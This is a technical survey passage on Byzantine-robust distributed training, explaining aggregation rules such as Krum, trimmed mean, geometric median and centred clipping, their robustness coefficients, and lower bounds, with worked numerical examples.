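The constants are slightly too small, because the last line of the printed proof treats the honest gradient at θ̂ as equal to the aggregate there, and the two may differ by √κ · G. Applying the triangle inequality twice repairs the proof and gives 9κG² + 6LΔ₀/T. The factor of 9 is necessary in the worst case. On a one-parameter quadratic loss, errors of length √κ · G can make the aggregates in all later rounds about 2√κ · G long. A starting point whose gradient is almost 3√κ · G long can have an aggregate just shorter than those, so the server would return the starting point. Returning the model from a random round avoids this problem, because that model's expected squared gradient norm is exactly the average that the sound inequality bounds.

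None of this affects the main message of the theorem, which is that the floor is proportional to κG². The rule contributes κ and the data contribute G². If all honest workers have the same data and there is no noise, G² is zero, and training reaches a stationary point with any finite κ. In all other cases, halving κ halves the guaranteed floor, which gives a reason to look for the rule with the smallest κ. (How small κ can be depends on f/n.)

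### From learning back to averaging

The theorem shows that a good estimate of the honest mean is sufficient for learning. *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) proves that a learner without such an estimate still can't beat the limits of averaging, at least if its guarantee covers all smooth losses. Such a learner might, for example, exchange whole models or test them on each worker's data.

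Estimating the honest mean can be turned into a learning problem. Suppose a server has received the vectors x₁, …, xₙ and must estimate the honest mean x̄. It can run the learner with the made-up loss ‖θ − xⱼ‖² for each worker j. The gradient of this loss is 2(θ − xⱼ), so the average gradient over the honest workers is 2(θ − x̄), which is zero only at θ = x̄. A learner that finds parameters where this average gradient is small has therefore found a good estimate of x̄.

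The learner's accuracy guarantee also bounds the error of the mean estimate. Let D be the largest distance between two honest vectors, and K the largest distance between two honest gradients at the same parameters. For the made-up losses, K = 2D at every θ. If the learner guarantees that the average honest gradient at θ̂ has length at most C · K, then 2‖θ̂ − x̄‖ ≤ 2C · D, so the estimate lies within C · D of the honest mean.

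The same argument applies to the robustness coefficient. With the losses ½‖θ − xⱼ‖², the honest workers' average gradient is θ − x̄, and G² equals the variance of their vectors. A learner that guarantees ‖∇h(θ̂)‖² ≤ cG², whichever n − f workers are honest, is therefore an (f, c)-robust aggregation rule, so its c cannot be smaller than the best rule's κ.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues study a harder setting, without a trusted server. All n machines communicate directly, messages may be arbitrarily delayed, and each honest machine ends up with its own vector. They define C-averaging agreement as bringing the honest machines' vectors as close together as desired while keeping their average within C · D of the initial honest mean. A C-collaborative learner must likewise bring the honest machines' models within δ of one another, and the honest gradient at the average of those models must have length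 at most (1 + δ)C · K.

Their theorems link the two problems in both directions. Given a method for C-averaging agreement, each machine repeats the following steps:

1. It computes a gradient on a random batch of its own data.
2. It runs averaging agreement on the gradients, more precisely in later rounds.
3. It takes a small step, of size δ/(12L), along the agreed gradient.
4. It runs averaging agreement once more, on the parameters, so that the models don't drift apart.

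The machines run for a number of rounds that grows as 1/δ³, then return their models from a randomly chosen round. This solves C-collaborative learning if the batches grow suitably. Conversely, a C-collaborative learner yields (1 + δ)C-averaging agreement for any δ > 0. The equivalence still holds with a trusted server, and the learner can then skip averaging the parameters because there is only one model.

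The reduction to averaging assumes that the losses are L-smooth and never negative, that the gradient noise has bounded variance and is independent between machines, and that the machines know an upper bound on their initial losses. K must also be greater than zero. When all honest machines have the same data, a separate algorithm brings the gradient as close to zero as desired, because larger batches can remove the remaining differences between honest gradients.

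Because of this equivalence, researchers can prove limits on learning without analysing any learning algorithm. For instance, El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that even without message delays, no method can achieve averaging agreement with C below f/(n − f). So if 10 of 100 workers are Byzantine, no learner can guarantee an honest gradient shorter than about a ninth of K. This limit is for the worst case over all smooth losses, so a learner may do better on a particular dataset.

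### Byzantine workers as a source of inexact gradients

Optimisation theory has long dealt with gradients that are wrong for harmless reasons, such as rounding or numerical approximation. The descent inequality does not depend on where the error comes from, so results about such gradients should carry over to training with Byzantine workers. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, make this connection precise. They allow the honest workers' disagreement to grow with the gradient, so that the honest variance is at most G² + B²‖∇h(θ)‖² for some constant B. The output of an (f, κ)-robust rule then satisfies

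‖R − ∇h(θ)‖² ≤ κG² + κB²‖∇h(θ)‖².

The term κG² is an absolute error, which is still present at a minimum, and κB²‖∇h(θ)‖² is a relative error, which shrinks with the gradient. *Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization* (Berahas, Cao and Scheinberg, 2026) surveys methods that work with inexact information and includes Byzantine-robust gradients as an example. In its analysis, absolute errors generally limit the accuracy an algorithm can guarantee, while relative errors often do little harm if they are small enough.

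Inserting the bound into the descent inequality shows what "small enough" means here. A step lowers the loss by at least

((1 − κB²)‖∇h(θ)‖² − κG²)/(2L),

so κB² must be less than 1 for the guarantee to be of any use. For losses that curve upwards at a rate of at least μ in every direction, Gaucher and colleagues take an existing theorem on inexact gradients and conclude that the loss approaches its minimum to within

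κG²/(μ(1 − κB²)).

If a rule's κ is close to the smallest possible value and the Byzantine fraction is small enough, this bound matches the known lower bound up to a constant factor. Treating the attack as an error in the gradient therefore worsens the bound by at most a constant factor in this setting. The paper describes this as somewhat surprising, since one might expect a server to gain from knowing which worker sent which vector.

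The inexact-gradient view also makes it easier to design faster algorithms, because their proofs need not treat Byzantine workers directly. Plain gradient descent needs a number of rounds proportional to L/μ, while accelerated methods need only about √(L/μ). Earlier analyses of acceleration required the relative error κB² to be below about μ/L, but Gaucher and colleagues give an accelerated method that works up to about √(μ/L). If L/μ is 100, this method needs roughly a tenth as many rounds as gradient descent, and the permitted relative error rises from about 0.01 to 0.1, constants aside. Gradient descent tolerates a relative error up to 1, so the accelerated method tolerates fewer Byzantine workers.

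When workers use random batches, it matters which worker sent each vector. Gradient noise spreads out the honest vectors, so if the server treats each round separately, a Byzantine worker can hide a biased vector within that spread every time. If the server or the workers combine each worker's gradients over many rounds, the honest noise largely averages out, while a persistent bias remains. Gaucher and colleagues point out that the server must know the workers' identities to reach the optimal error with noisy gradients.

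## Which estimators serve as aggregation rules, and how do they work?

Most aggregation rules adapt an estimator that statisticians used for contaminated data. The simplest treat each parameter separately. Others compare whole vectors, either to find a central point or to select some of the workers. Centred clipping limits how far each worker can pull the result. In the running example, n = 5 and f = 1. The honest workers send (1.0, 0.2), (1.2, 0.0), (0.8, 0.1) and (1.0, 0.0), whose mean is (1.0, 0.075), and the Byzantine worker sends (−6, 4).

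### One parameter at a time

The coordinate-wise median treats each of the d parameters separately. The server sorts the n values it received for a parameter and takes the middle one, or the average of the middle two if n is even. In the example, the output is (1.0, 0.1).

Sorting takes time of order nd log n. A selection algorithm finds the middle value without sorting the rest, which reduces the time to order nd on average, according to *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*. Computing the plain average also takes time of order nd.

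The coordinate-wise median may not resemble any vector that a worker sent. If three honest workers send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the median is (0, 0, 0), so the model does not move, although the average would have moved it along all three axes.

A median estimates the middle of a distribution, which may differ from its mean. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* gives the example of a distribution with density 3/x⁴ for x ≥ 1, which has a mean of 1.5 and a median of about 1.26. A server that takes medians would be wrong by about 0.24 with any number of workers, even if all of them were honest.

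Large batches reduce this bias. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analyse gradient descent with the coordinate-wise median when each worker's gradient is an average over many examples. Such averages follow a nearly symmetric bell curve, so their median lies close to their mean. The rule is then a version of the median of means, a statistical method that dates back at least to 1983. It splits a sample into subsets, averages each one and takes the median of the averages. Here, each worker averages the gradients for one subset.

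Yin and colleagues also study the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, which applies another standard estimator from one-dimensional statistics to each parameter. It discards the f largest and f smallest values and averages the remaining n − 2f. In the example, the server averages 0.8, 1.0 and 1.0 for the first parameter and 0.0, 0.1 and 0.2 for the second, which gives about (0.93, 0.10). The first coordinate is a little low because the server discarded the honest 1.2 along with the Byzantine −6.

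If a Byzantine worker's number survives the trimming, the server has discarded f numbers at least as large. At most f − 1 of those come from the other Byzantine workers, so at least one comes from an honest worker. The same argument applies to the f smallest numbers. Every surviving number therefore lies between two values from honest workers, and so does the average of the surviving numbers.

The trimmed mean takes about as much computation as the median, since the server again has to sort or select values. It requires the value of f or an upper bound on it. With f = 0 the rule is the plain average, and with n = 5 and f = 2 it is the median.

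*Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* proposes a variant of the trimmed mean called the mean around the median. For each parameter, the server finds the median and averages the n − f numbers closest to it. In the example, this removes only −6 and 4, and the output is exactly the honest mean. The variant discards only f numbers, whereas the trimmed mean always discards 2f, at least f of them honest.

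Treating parameters separately also protects against faults that the usual threat model excludes. Suppose a faulty network corrupts one number in each of five workers' vectors, each in a different position. A server that returns one of the received vectors will then include a wrong number in its update. The coordinate-wise median instead uses five numbers for each parameter, at most one of which is wrong. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* proves that the median and the mean around the median are resilient to such faults as long as fewer than half of the numbers for each parameter are wrong.

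### The point with the smallest total distance

The geometric median treats each gradient as a single point in d dimensions. It is the vector z that minimises

‖z − g₁‖ + … + ‖z − gₙ‖.

The plain average minimises the sum of squared distances to the gradients. The coordinate-wise median minimises the sum of distances to them when the distance between two vectors is the sum of the absolute differences between their coordinates.

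Fermat posed the geometric median problem for three points, and Torricelli solved it. Alfred Weber wrote about the problem in a 1909 book on where to locate industry. The geometric median is unique if the inputs don't all lie on one line.

If each input pulls z towards itself with the same force, whatever its distance, the geometric median is where these forces cancel, unless it coincides with one of the inputs. A Byzantine worker can choose the direction of its pull, but cannot make it stronger by moving its input further away.

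A short calculation turns this into a bound. Suppose every honest vector lies within a distance s of the honest mean, and let δ be the distance from the honest mean to the geometric median. Now compare the total distances from these two points:

- Each of the f Byzantine vectors is at most δ closer to the geometric median than to the honest mean.
- Each of the n − f honest vectors is at most s away from the honest mean and at least δ − s away from the geometric median, so its distance grows by at least δ − 2s.

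The geometric median has the smallest total, so the changes cannot add up to more than zero. Hence (n − f)(δ − 2s) − fδ ≤ 0, or

δ ≤ 2s(n − f)/(n − 2f).

*Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* proves a lemma with the same constant. The constant is 8/3 when one of five workers is Byzantine and 6 when 40 per cent are, and it grows without limit as the Byzantine share approaches one half. In the example, s is about 0.21, so the bound is 0.57, but the actual error is 0.064.

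### Computing the geometric median

No closed formula gives the geometric median in general, so servers approximate it. The usual method, which Weiszfeld published in 1937, computes a series of weighted averages:

1. Start from some estimate z, such as the plain average.
2. Give each worker the weight 1/‖z − gᵢ‖.
3. Replace z with the weighted average of the gᵢ, and return to step 2.

In the example, z starts at the plain average (−0.4, 0.86) and moves to (0.58, 0.31), then (0.86, 0.15), then (0.89, 0.11). It eventually settles at about (0.946, 0.109). By then the Byzantine worker's share of the total weight has fallen from 20 per cent to about 0.4 per cent.

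The method fails if z lands exactly on one of the inputs, because computing the weight would then require dividing by zero. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, prevent this by replacing any distance below a small number ν with ν. They prove that this smoothed version converges and report good solutions after three to five iterations, each taking time of order nd. A theoretical algorithm takes time of order nd log³(1/γ) to find a point whose total distance is at most 1 + γ times the minimum, but Pillutla and colleagues consider its practical use unclear.

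Their method is designed for secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets a server learn the average of the workers' vectors without seeing any single one. Medians and sorting do not fit such protocols easily, but every step of Weiszfeld's method is a weighted average. The server broadcasts z, each worker computes its own weight, and the protocol returns the weighted average. With three iterations, communication costs three times as much as for a plain average. (In their system the workers send updated models rather than gradients, but the aggregation works in the same way.)

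As the paper makes clear, this arrangement does not fully protect against Byzantine workers, because it assumes that a worker with a corrupted vector still computes its weight honestly. A worker that misreported its weight could take over the average again, and the server could not check the weight because it never sees the vectors. A server that receives the vectors openly can avoid this problem by computing the weights itself.

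### The geometric median of group means

When workers are honest, averaging removes more noise than a median does. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* combines the two. The server divides the workers into k groups of equal size, averages the gradients within each group, and takes the geometric median of the k averages. Setting k to 1 gives the plain average, and setting it to the number of workers gives the geometric median of all the gradients.

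A single Byzantine worker can ruin its group's average, so f Byzantine workers can ruin up to f groups. The number of groups k must therefore be greater than 2f to keep clean groups in the majority. If 5 of 100 workers are Byzantine, the server might form 20 groups of five. At least 15 of the group averages are then clean, each with a fifth of the noise variance of a single gradient. If 25 workers are Byzantine, the server must form more than 50 groups, and equal groups then contain only one worker each. The running example has the same difficulty, because its five workers can only be divided equally into one group of five or five groups of one.

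The paper recommends setting k slightly above 2f. With more groups, the rule tolerates more Byzantine workers, but the error bound grows with the square root of k. The paper suggests that this trade-off may be an artifact of the proof. Because the rule uses nothing from past rounds, the analysis also allows the attacker to control different workers in each round, as long as there are never more than f at once.

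If the server only approximates the geometric median, a Byzantine worker may be able to make the error arbitrarily large. A point whose total distance to the inputs is within a factor of 1 + γ of the minimum may have an additional error proportional to γ times the length of the longest input, and a Byzantine worker can make that input as long as it likes. The server therefore discards group averages above a certain length before it looks for the median. With this step, its work per round is of order nd + fd log³ N, where N is the total number of training examples.

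### Choosing one vector: Krum

Krum returns one of the n received vectors. Blanchard and colleagues named it after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire. Unlike the failed rule that adds up the squared distances to all the other vectors, Krum ignores the most remote ones:

1. The server computes the squared distance between every pair of vectors.
2. For each worker i, it adds up the squared distances from gᵢ to the n − f − 2 vectors nearest to it. This sum is the worker's score.
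3. It returns the vector with the lowest score. If several workers tie, it takes the one with the smallest identifier.

In the example, each score covers the two nearest vectors:

| Vector | Squared distances to its two nearest vectors | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (1.0, 0.2) | 0.04 + 0.05 | 0.09 |
| (1.2, 0.0) | 0.04 + 0.08 | 0.12 |
| (0.8, 0.1) | 0.05 + 0.05 | 0.10 |
| (1.0, 0.0) | 0.04 + 0.04 | 0.08 |
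| (−6, 4) | 61.45 + 63.44 | 124.89 |

Krum picks (1.0, 0.0). Its squared distance from the honest mean is about 0.006.

Krum selects a vector in a crowded region, much as some estimators of a distribution's mode select the point with the closest neighbours. An attacker can try to exploit this by sending a vector close to several honest ones. If the Byzantine worker sends (1.1, −0.1) instead, its vector's score is 0.04. The scores of (1.0, 0.0) and (1.2, 0.0) fall to 0.06 because they now have a closer neighbour, but Krum still selects the Byzantine vector.

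That vector does limited harm. It lies 0.20 from the honest mean, as far away as the honest (0.8, 0.1). Blanchard and colleagues prove that Krum's choice always stays near the honest vectors if their noise is limited and n is greater than 2f + 2. The argument runs as follows when Krum picks a Byzantine vector b, with D as the largest distance between two honest vectors:

- The score of b is no higher than that of any honest vector, since otherwise Krum would have picked the honest one.
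- An honest vector has n − f − 2 neighbours that count towards its score, which leaves f + 1 other vectors that do not. At most f of these are Byzantine, so at least one is honest. The neighbours are at least as close as that honest vector, and hence no further away than D, even if they are Byzantine themselves. The honest score is therefore at most (n − f − 2)D².
- At least n − 2f − 2 of b's own neighbours are honest, because only f workers are Byzantine.

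Dividing the bound on the score by this number shows that the average squared distance from b to its honest neighbours is at most

D²(n − f − 2)/(n − 2f − 2).

In the example, D² is 0.17, so the bound is 0.34, while the actual value for (1.1, −0.1) is 0.02. The attacker can make Krum choose its vector only by keeping that vector close to honest ones. The condition on n ensures that b has at least one honest neighbour.

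Krum takes time of order n²(d + log n), most of it spent computing pairwise distances. With 100 workers, it compares 4,950 pairs of vectors, whereas plain averaging adds up only 100 vectors.

Bareilles and colleagues define Krum with n − f neighbours including the vector itself, so they count one more of the other vectors than Blanchard and colleagues do. This can change which vector Krum picks. With the Byzantine vector at (1.1, −0.1), their version picks the honest vector (1.0, 0.0), whose score is proportional to 0.10, over the Byzantine vector, whose score is proportional to 0.14. Their version also remains meaningful for three workers with one Byzantine, where the original counts no neighbours and gives every vector a score of zero.

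### Averaging the best vectors: Multi-Krum

Krum outputs only one worker's gradient, so the noise in its output doesn't shrink as more honest workers join. Multi-Krum averages the m vectors with the lowest scores. In the example, m = 2 gives the average of (1.0, 0.0) and (1.0, 0.2), which is (1.0, 0.1), and m = 4 gives exactly the honest workers' mean. Ranking the vectors takes little extra time because the server has already computed the scores.

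Published upper limits on m differ. *AGGREGATHOR*, by Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues, allows any m up to n − f − 2 and requires n ≥ 2f + 3. Bareilles and colleagues require only n > 2f and allow m up to n − f, the value that gives the smallest of their upper bounds on κ.

Bareilles and colleagues say that no theoretical guarantee existed for the rule before theirs, but Damaskinos and colleagues had already stated a proof of a weaker property in 2019. That property, weak Byzantine resilience, means that training converges to a region where the loss is nearly flat, whereas the newer proof bounds κ.

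An implementation also has to handle infinity and the special value "not a number". A Byzantine worker may send either, and comparisons and distances involving them don't behave as the definitions assume. Damaskinos and colleagues built support for these values into their version of Multi-Krum and consider it crucial against real attackers.

### Averaging the tightest group

Krum is partly a faster substitute for minimum-diameter averaging, which Blanchard and colleagues considered too computationally demanding. Under that rule, the server examines every possible group of n − f vectors and returns the average of the group with the smallest diameter. A group's diameter is the largest distance between any two of its members. Rousseeuw's minimum volume ellipsoid, a robust estimator from the 1980s, relies on a similar search for the smallest ellipsoid that covers about half of the data.

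The example has five groups of four. The honest group has a diameter of 0.41, and every group that includes (−6, 4) has a diameter above 8, so the rule returns the mean of the honest group.

It is easy to see why this works in general. The honest workers form one of the candidate groups, so the chosen group's diameter is at most D. Since both groups contain more than half of the workers, they share at least one vector. Any vector in either group is within D of the shared one, so replacing an honest vector with a Byzantine one changes the sum by at most 2D. The chosen group differs from the honest one in at most f members, so its average lies within

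2fD/(n − f)

of the honest mean. If 10 of 100 workers are Byzantine, that is about 0.22D. The limit f/(n − f) on averaging agreement implies that no rule can guarantee better than half of this.

The drawback is the number of groups. There are 2,380 ways to leave out 4 of 17 workers, and about 17 trillion ways to leave out 10 of 100. For a fixed Byzantine fraction, the number of groups grows exponentially with n. A large number of parameters is not the main obstacle, because the server needs to compute each distance only once.

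El-Mhamdi and colleagues nevertheless use the rule in their method for machines without a trusted server. When messages may be arbitrarily late, this method requires n ≥ 6f + 1, and its accuracy is within a constant factor of the best possible when nearly all machines are honest. Their alternative combines the coordinate-wise trimmed mean with a protocol that stops a machine from sending different messages to different recipients. It requires n ≥ 3f + 1, the weakest requirement possible in that setting, and avoids the exponential search.

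### Limiting each worker's pull: centred clipping

Centred clipping keeps every worker in the average but limits how far each of them can move it. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* introduced the rule. The server holds a guess v of the honest mean, usually the aggregate from the previous round, and a radius r. It then takes four steps:

1. It subtracts v from each received vector.
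2. It shortens every difference longer than r to length r, without changing its direction.
3. It averages the n differences.
4. It adds the result to v.

As a formula, the new estimate is

v + (1/n) Σ (gᵢ − v) · min(1, r/‖gᵢ − v‖).

The server can repeat these steps with the new estimate in place of v. Each Byzantine vector can move the estimate by at most r/n per iteration. Centred clipping changes only the honest gradients that are more than r from the guess. Shortening the gradients themselves before averaging would also limit Byzantine influence, but it would change every honest gradient longer than r.

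Suppose in the example v is (0.9, 0.1) and r is 0.4. All the honest vectors lie within 0.4 of v, so the server leaves their differences from v unchanged. The Byzantine vector is about 7.9 away, and the server shortens its difference to 0.4. One iteration gives (0.910, 0.119), and further iterations approach (0.913, 0.124), which is 0.1 from the honest mean. The output would be almost the same if the Byzantine worker had sent a vector a million times as long.

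When the estimate stops moving, the four honest differences balance the Byzantine pull of length r, so the estimate is r/4 from the honest mean. If f remote Byzantine vectors lie in the same direction and no honest vector is beyond the radius, the error is rf/(n − f).

If all the honest workers send the same vector, the honest variance is zero and the geometric median returns that vector exactly, but centred clipping with a fixed radius r still ends up rf/(n − f) away. A fixed r therefore gives no finite κ, and the server has to choose r in proportion to the honest spread, which it can't observe directly. Too small a radius also slows convergence, because no iteration can move the estimate by more than r. If the initial guess is ten radii from the honest mean, the server needs at least ten iterations to reach it.

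Huber's 1964 estimator, a compromise between the mean and the median, is the statistical precursor of these rules. It minimises a sum in which short distances count by their squares and long ones in proportion to their length. Repeated centred clipping and Pillutla and colleagues' smoothed geometric median both minimise the same kind of sum for vectors, with the smoothed median using ν in place of the clipping radius r. Pillutla and colleagues set ν to one millionth, so their result is practically the geometric median, whereas a very large radius gives the plain average.

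Each iteration takes O(nd) time. The server needs only the sum of the clipped differences, so *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* describes the rule as compatible with secure aggregation. But if the workers clip their own vectors before encrypting them, the server needs a way to verify the clipping, as it does for the weights in Weiszfeld's method.

### The rules on two attacks

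The vector (−6, 4) is easy to recognise, and several rules remove it completely. The results are different for (1.1, −0.1), which lies among the honest vectors. The table shows the squared error for both. Multi-Krum uses m = 4, and centred clipping runs one iteration from (0.9, 0.1) with r = 0.4.

| Rule | Error with (−6, 4) | Error with (1.1, −0.1) | Order of running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2.58 | 0.0016 | nd |
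| Coordinate-wise median | 0.0006 | 0.0056 | nd on average |
| Trimmed mean | 0.0051 | 0.0028 | nd on average |
| Geometric median | 0.0040 | 0.0050 | nd per iteration |
| Krum | 0.0056 | 0.0406 | n²(d + log n) |
| Multi-Krum | 0 | 0.0081 | n²(d + log n) |
| Minimum-diameter averaging | 0 | 0.0081 | exponential in n |
| Centred clipping | 0.0100 | 0.0016 | nd per iteration |

The plain average does best against the second attack because it gives the Byzantine vector a weight of only one fifth. Centred clipping produces the same output, since no vector lies outside the clipping radius. Multi-Krum and minimum-diameter averaging both exclude the honest vector (0.8, 0.1) and keep the Byzantine one.

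Krum's squared error of 0.0406 is about 1.5 times the honest variance of 0.027, so the original version's κ is at least 1.5 for five workers, one of them Byzantine. The second attack was not designed to be the worst case, so neither column can be used to rank the rules by their guarantees.

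## How accurate can any rule be?

The robustness coefficient κ bounds a rule's squared error, relative to the honest variance, on every input. No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f). When few workers are Byzantine, the trimmed mean has a κ within a constant factor of this lower bound. Krum and the medians have a much larger κ unless the server first averages some of the vectors.

### The floor

Allouah and colleagues prove the floor with a single parameter. Suppose that n − f workers send 0 and the other f send 1. The server can't tell which of two cases it is in:

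- The f workers that sent 1 are Byzantine. The honest mean and the honest variance are both 0, so the guarantee allows no error, and the rule must return 0.
- The f workers that sent 1 are honest, and f of those that sent 0 are Byzantine. The honest mean is then f/(n − f), and the honest variance is f(n − 2f)/(n − f)².

The rule receives the same numbers either way, so it returns 0 in both cases. If the ones are honest, its squared error is f²/(n − f)². Dividing this by the honest variance gives

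κ ≥ f/(n − 2f).

With ten workers, the floor on κ is 0.125 for one Byzantine worker, 0.33 for two and 2 for four. A κ of 1 means that the rule's squared error can be as large as the average squared error of the honest workers. The floor exceeds 1 when more than a third of the workers are Byzantine.

The median attains the lower bound on κ in at least one case, when there are three workers and one is Byzantine. The median of three numbers always lies between the two honest ones, so its distance from their mean is at most half the gap between them. Half the gap is exactly their standard deviation, so κ is 1, which equals f/(n − 2f). The same holds for the coordinate-wise median in any number of dimensions, because squared errors and variances add up over the coordinates.

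Allouah and colleagues use a similar pair of cases to limit learning algorithms of any kind. If the honest workers' gradients differ by up to G², no algorithm can guarantee a squared gradient norm below

(1/4) · f/(n − 2f) · G².

The factor of 1/4 appears because a learner might know G² in advance. If it can't tell which of two means is the honest one, it can then choose their midpoint and halve its worst error. An (f, κ)-robust rule can't do this, because its guarantee requires an exact answer whenever the honest vectors agree.

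The limit remains even if the guarantee only has to hold on average. Fedin and Gorbunov (2023), in *Byzantine-Robust Loopless Stochastic Variance-Reduced Gradient*, cite a lower bound for this weaker requirement, under which the expected squared error is still at least of order f/n times the honest spread. The spread itself can change, however. Otsuka, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling*, note that the error due to gradient noise is unavoidable only for rules that use only the current gradients. Momentum can remove this error by averaging each worker's gradients over many rounds, but the differences that come from the workers' data remain no matter how many rounds the averages cover.

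### The guarantees of the standard rules

Allouah and colleagues proved upper bounds on κ for four rules. They used the version of Krum that counts n − f neighbours, including the vector itself. The last three columns give the values for ten workers.

| Rule | Bound on κ | f = 1 | f = 2 | f = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor for any rule | f/(n − 2f) | 0.125 | 0.33 | 2 |
| Trimmed mean | 6f(n − f)/(n − 2f)² | 0.84 | 2.67 | 36 |
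| Krum | 6(n − f)/(n − 2f) | 6.75 | 8 | 18 |
| Geometric median | 4(n − f)²/(n − 2f)² | 5.06 | 7.11 | 36 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 4(n − f)²/(n − 2f)² | 5.06 | 7.11 | 36 |

None of these bounds depends on the number of parameters, but some earlier bounds for the coordinate-wise rules grew with it. The constants are loose. For example, with three workers, one of them Byzantine, the formula for the coordinate-wise median gives 16, although the true value is 1.

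The important difference between the bounds appears when f/n is small. The trimmed mean's bound is then about 6f/n, so it shrinks along with the floor, which is about f/n. Krum's bound approaches 6, and the bound for the medians approaches 4. The training error allowed by the convergence theorem is proportional to κG², so reducing the share of Byzantine workers from ten per cent to one per cent improves the guarantee for the trimmed mean but hardly changes it for the other three rules.

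The trimmed mean does well because only a few terms in its average can be wrong. If we subtract the honest mean from every number for one parameter, the rule's error is the sum of the n − 2f surviving numbers, divided by n − 2f. The honest numbers now sum to zero, so we can subtract all of them from the sum of survivors without changing it. This cancels the honest survivors and leaves at most f Byzantine survivors minus at most 2f honest numbers that the server discarded.

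A Byzantine number survives only if there are discarded honest numbers on both sides of it. Allouah and colleagues show that each Byzantine survivor can be paired with a different discarded honest number at least as far from the honest mean. The squares of the remaining terms therefore sum to at most twice the total for the honest workers, which is 2(n − f)V. The square of a sum of 3f terms is at most 3f times the sum of their squares, so the squared error is at most

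3f · 2(n − f)V/(n − 2f)².

This is the bound in the table. It is proportional to f because only about 3f terms fail to cancel.

Krum returns a single vector, and a median takes the middle one or two values for each parameter, so neither benefits from this cancellation. Suppose that 50 of 100 honest workers send −1, the other 50 send +1, and one Byzantine worker also sends +1. Then +1 has a majority of 51 to 50, so Krum and both medians return it. The honest mean is 0 and the honest variance is 1, so κ is at least 1 for all three rules. The floor for 101 workers, one of them Byzantine, is about 0.01. The trimmed mean discards one number from each end and returns 1/99, with a squared error of about 0.0001.

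The same example works for any number of Byzantine workers. If n − f is odd, the honest workers can't split evenly, but the ratio is still at least 1/3. The constants in Krum's and the medians' bounds therefore reflect a weakness of the rules, not of the proofs.

### Bucketing

A server can repair these rules by averaging some of the vectors before it aggregates them. One way is bucketing, from *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020). In every round, the server shuffles the n vectors, averages them in buckets of s, and applies Krum, a median or another rule to the bucket averages.

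When each bucket averages s vectors, the expected squared distance between two buckets of honest vectors is 1/s of that between two honest workers. But one Byzantine vector contaminates its whole bucket, so the fraction of contaminated buckets can be up to s times the fraction of Byzantine workers.

Karimireddy and colleagues make the buckets as large as the rule can tolerate. In their analysis, Krum tolerates a contaminated share of just under one quarter, and the medians just under one half. If the Byzantine share of the workers halves, the server can double the bucket size, which halves the variance between clean buckets. A rule with a constant κ then has an expected squared error proportional to f/n, which matches the floor.

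Their bound for the coordinate-wise median also contains a factor of d. They suspected that the factor came from measuring the noise by Euclidean length, because the median often did better than Krum in their experiments. Allouah and colleagues' later bound for the median doesn't have this factor.

Allouah and colleagues object to random grouping because, for any shuffle, some inputs keep their full variance. This happens when every bucket contains only equal vectors. Suppose four honest workers send −1 and four send +1, and the server averages random pairs. In 9 of the 105 possible pairings (about 9 per cent), both numbers in every pair are equal, so the variance doesn't fall.

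With eight workers on each side, this happens in about 0.5 per cent of the pairings, so complete failure soon becomes rare. The server draws the shuffle after the vectors arrive, so the attacker can't choose it. The objection matters more for the type of guarantee bucketing can give. Bucketing adds randomness even when the workers compute exact gradients, so a bound that must hold in every round can't assume the lower variance.

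### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Nearest-neighbour mixing, Allouah and colleagues' alternative, is deterministic. The server replaces each received vector with the average of the n − f vectors closest to it, including the vector itself. It then applies an ordinary rule to the n mixed vectors.

In the example with 101 workers, the server replaces each worker's vector with the average of the 100 vectors nearest to it. For a worker that sent −1, these are all 50 copies of −1 and 50 copies of +1, so its mixed value is 0. For a worker that sent +1, they are 51 copies of +1 and 49 of −1, so its mixed value is 0.02. The median of the mixed values is 0.02, so mixing reduces the median's squared error from 1 to 0.0004.

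The proof that this always helps when f/n is small starts from an honest vector gᵢ. At most f of the n − f vectors in its neighbourhood are Byzantine. The honest set also has n − f vectors, so the same number of honest vectors are missing from the neighbourhood. Vectors in both sets cancel when the honest mean is subtracted from the mixed vector, so the difference is a signed sum of at most 2f vectors, divided by n − f.

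These 2f vectors can't be too far from gᵢ. The neighbourhood consists of the nearest vectors, so its squared distances to gᵢ add up to no more than those of the honest set. The missing vectors belong to the honest set, so the same limit applies to them. Together with the rule for squaring a sum, this shows that the squared distance from the mixed vector to the honest mean is at most

4f/(n − f)

times the average squared distance from gᵢ to the honest vectors. Averaged over all honest gᵢ, that squared distance is 2V. The mixed versions of the honest vectors therefore lie, on average, within a squared distance of

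8fV/(n − f)

of the original honest mean. This quantity is the sum of the variance of the mixed honest vectors and the squared shift in their mean, so the bound limits both. A rule with coefficient κ then has a new coefficient κ′ after mixing, with

κ′ ≤ (8f/(n − f)) · (κ + 1).

If κ is constant, κ′ is of order f/n, the same order as the lower bound. Mixing therefore gives Krum and the medians the best possible dependence on the fraction of Byzantine workers, and the guarantee holds for every input.

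The constants are less impressive. The factor 8f/(n − f) is below 1 only if fewer than one in nine workers are Byzantine. With one Byzantine worker in 100, mixing improves the bound for the medians from 4.08 to 0.41. With 10 in 100, mixing makes the bound slightly worse, from 5.06 to 5.39. The trimmed mean without mixing has a bound of 0.06 with one Byzantine worker in 100 and 0.84 with 10.

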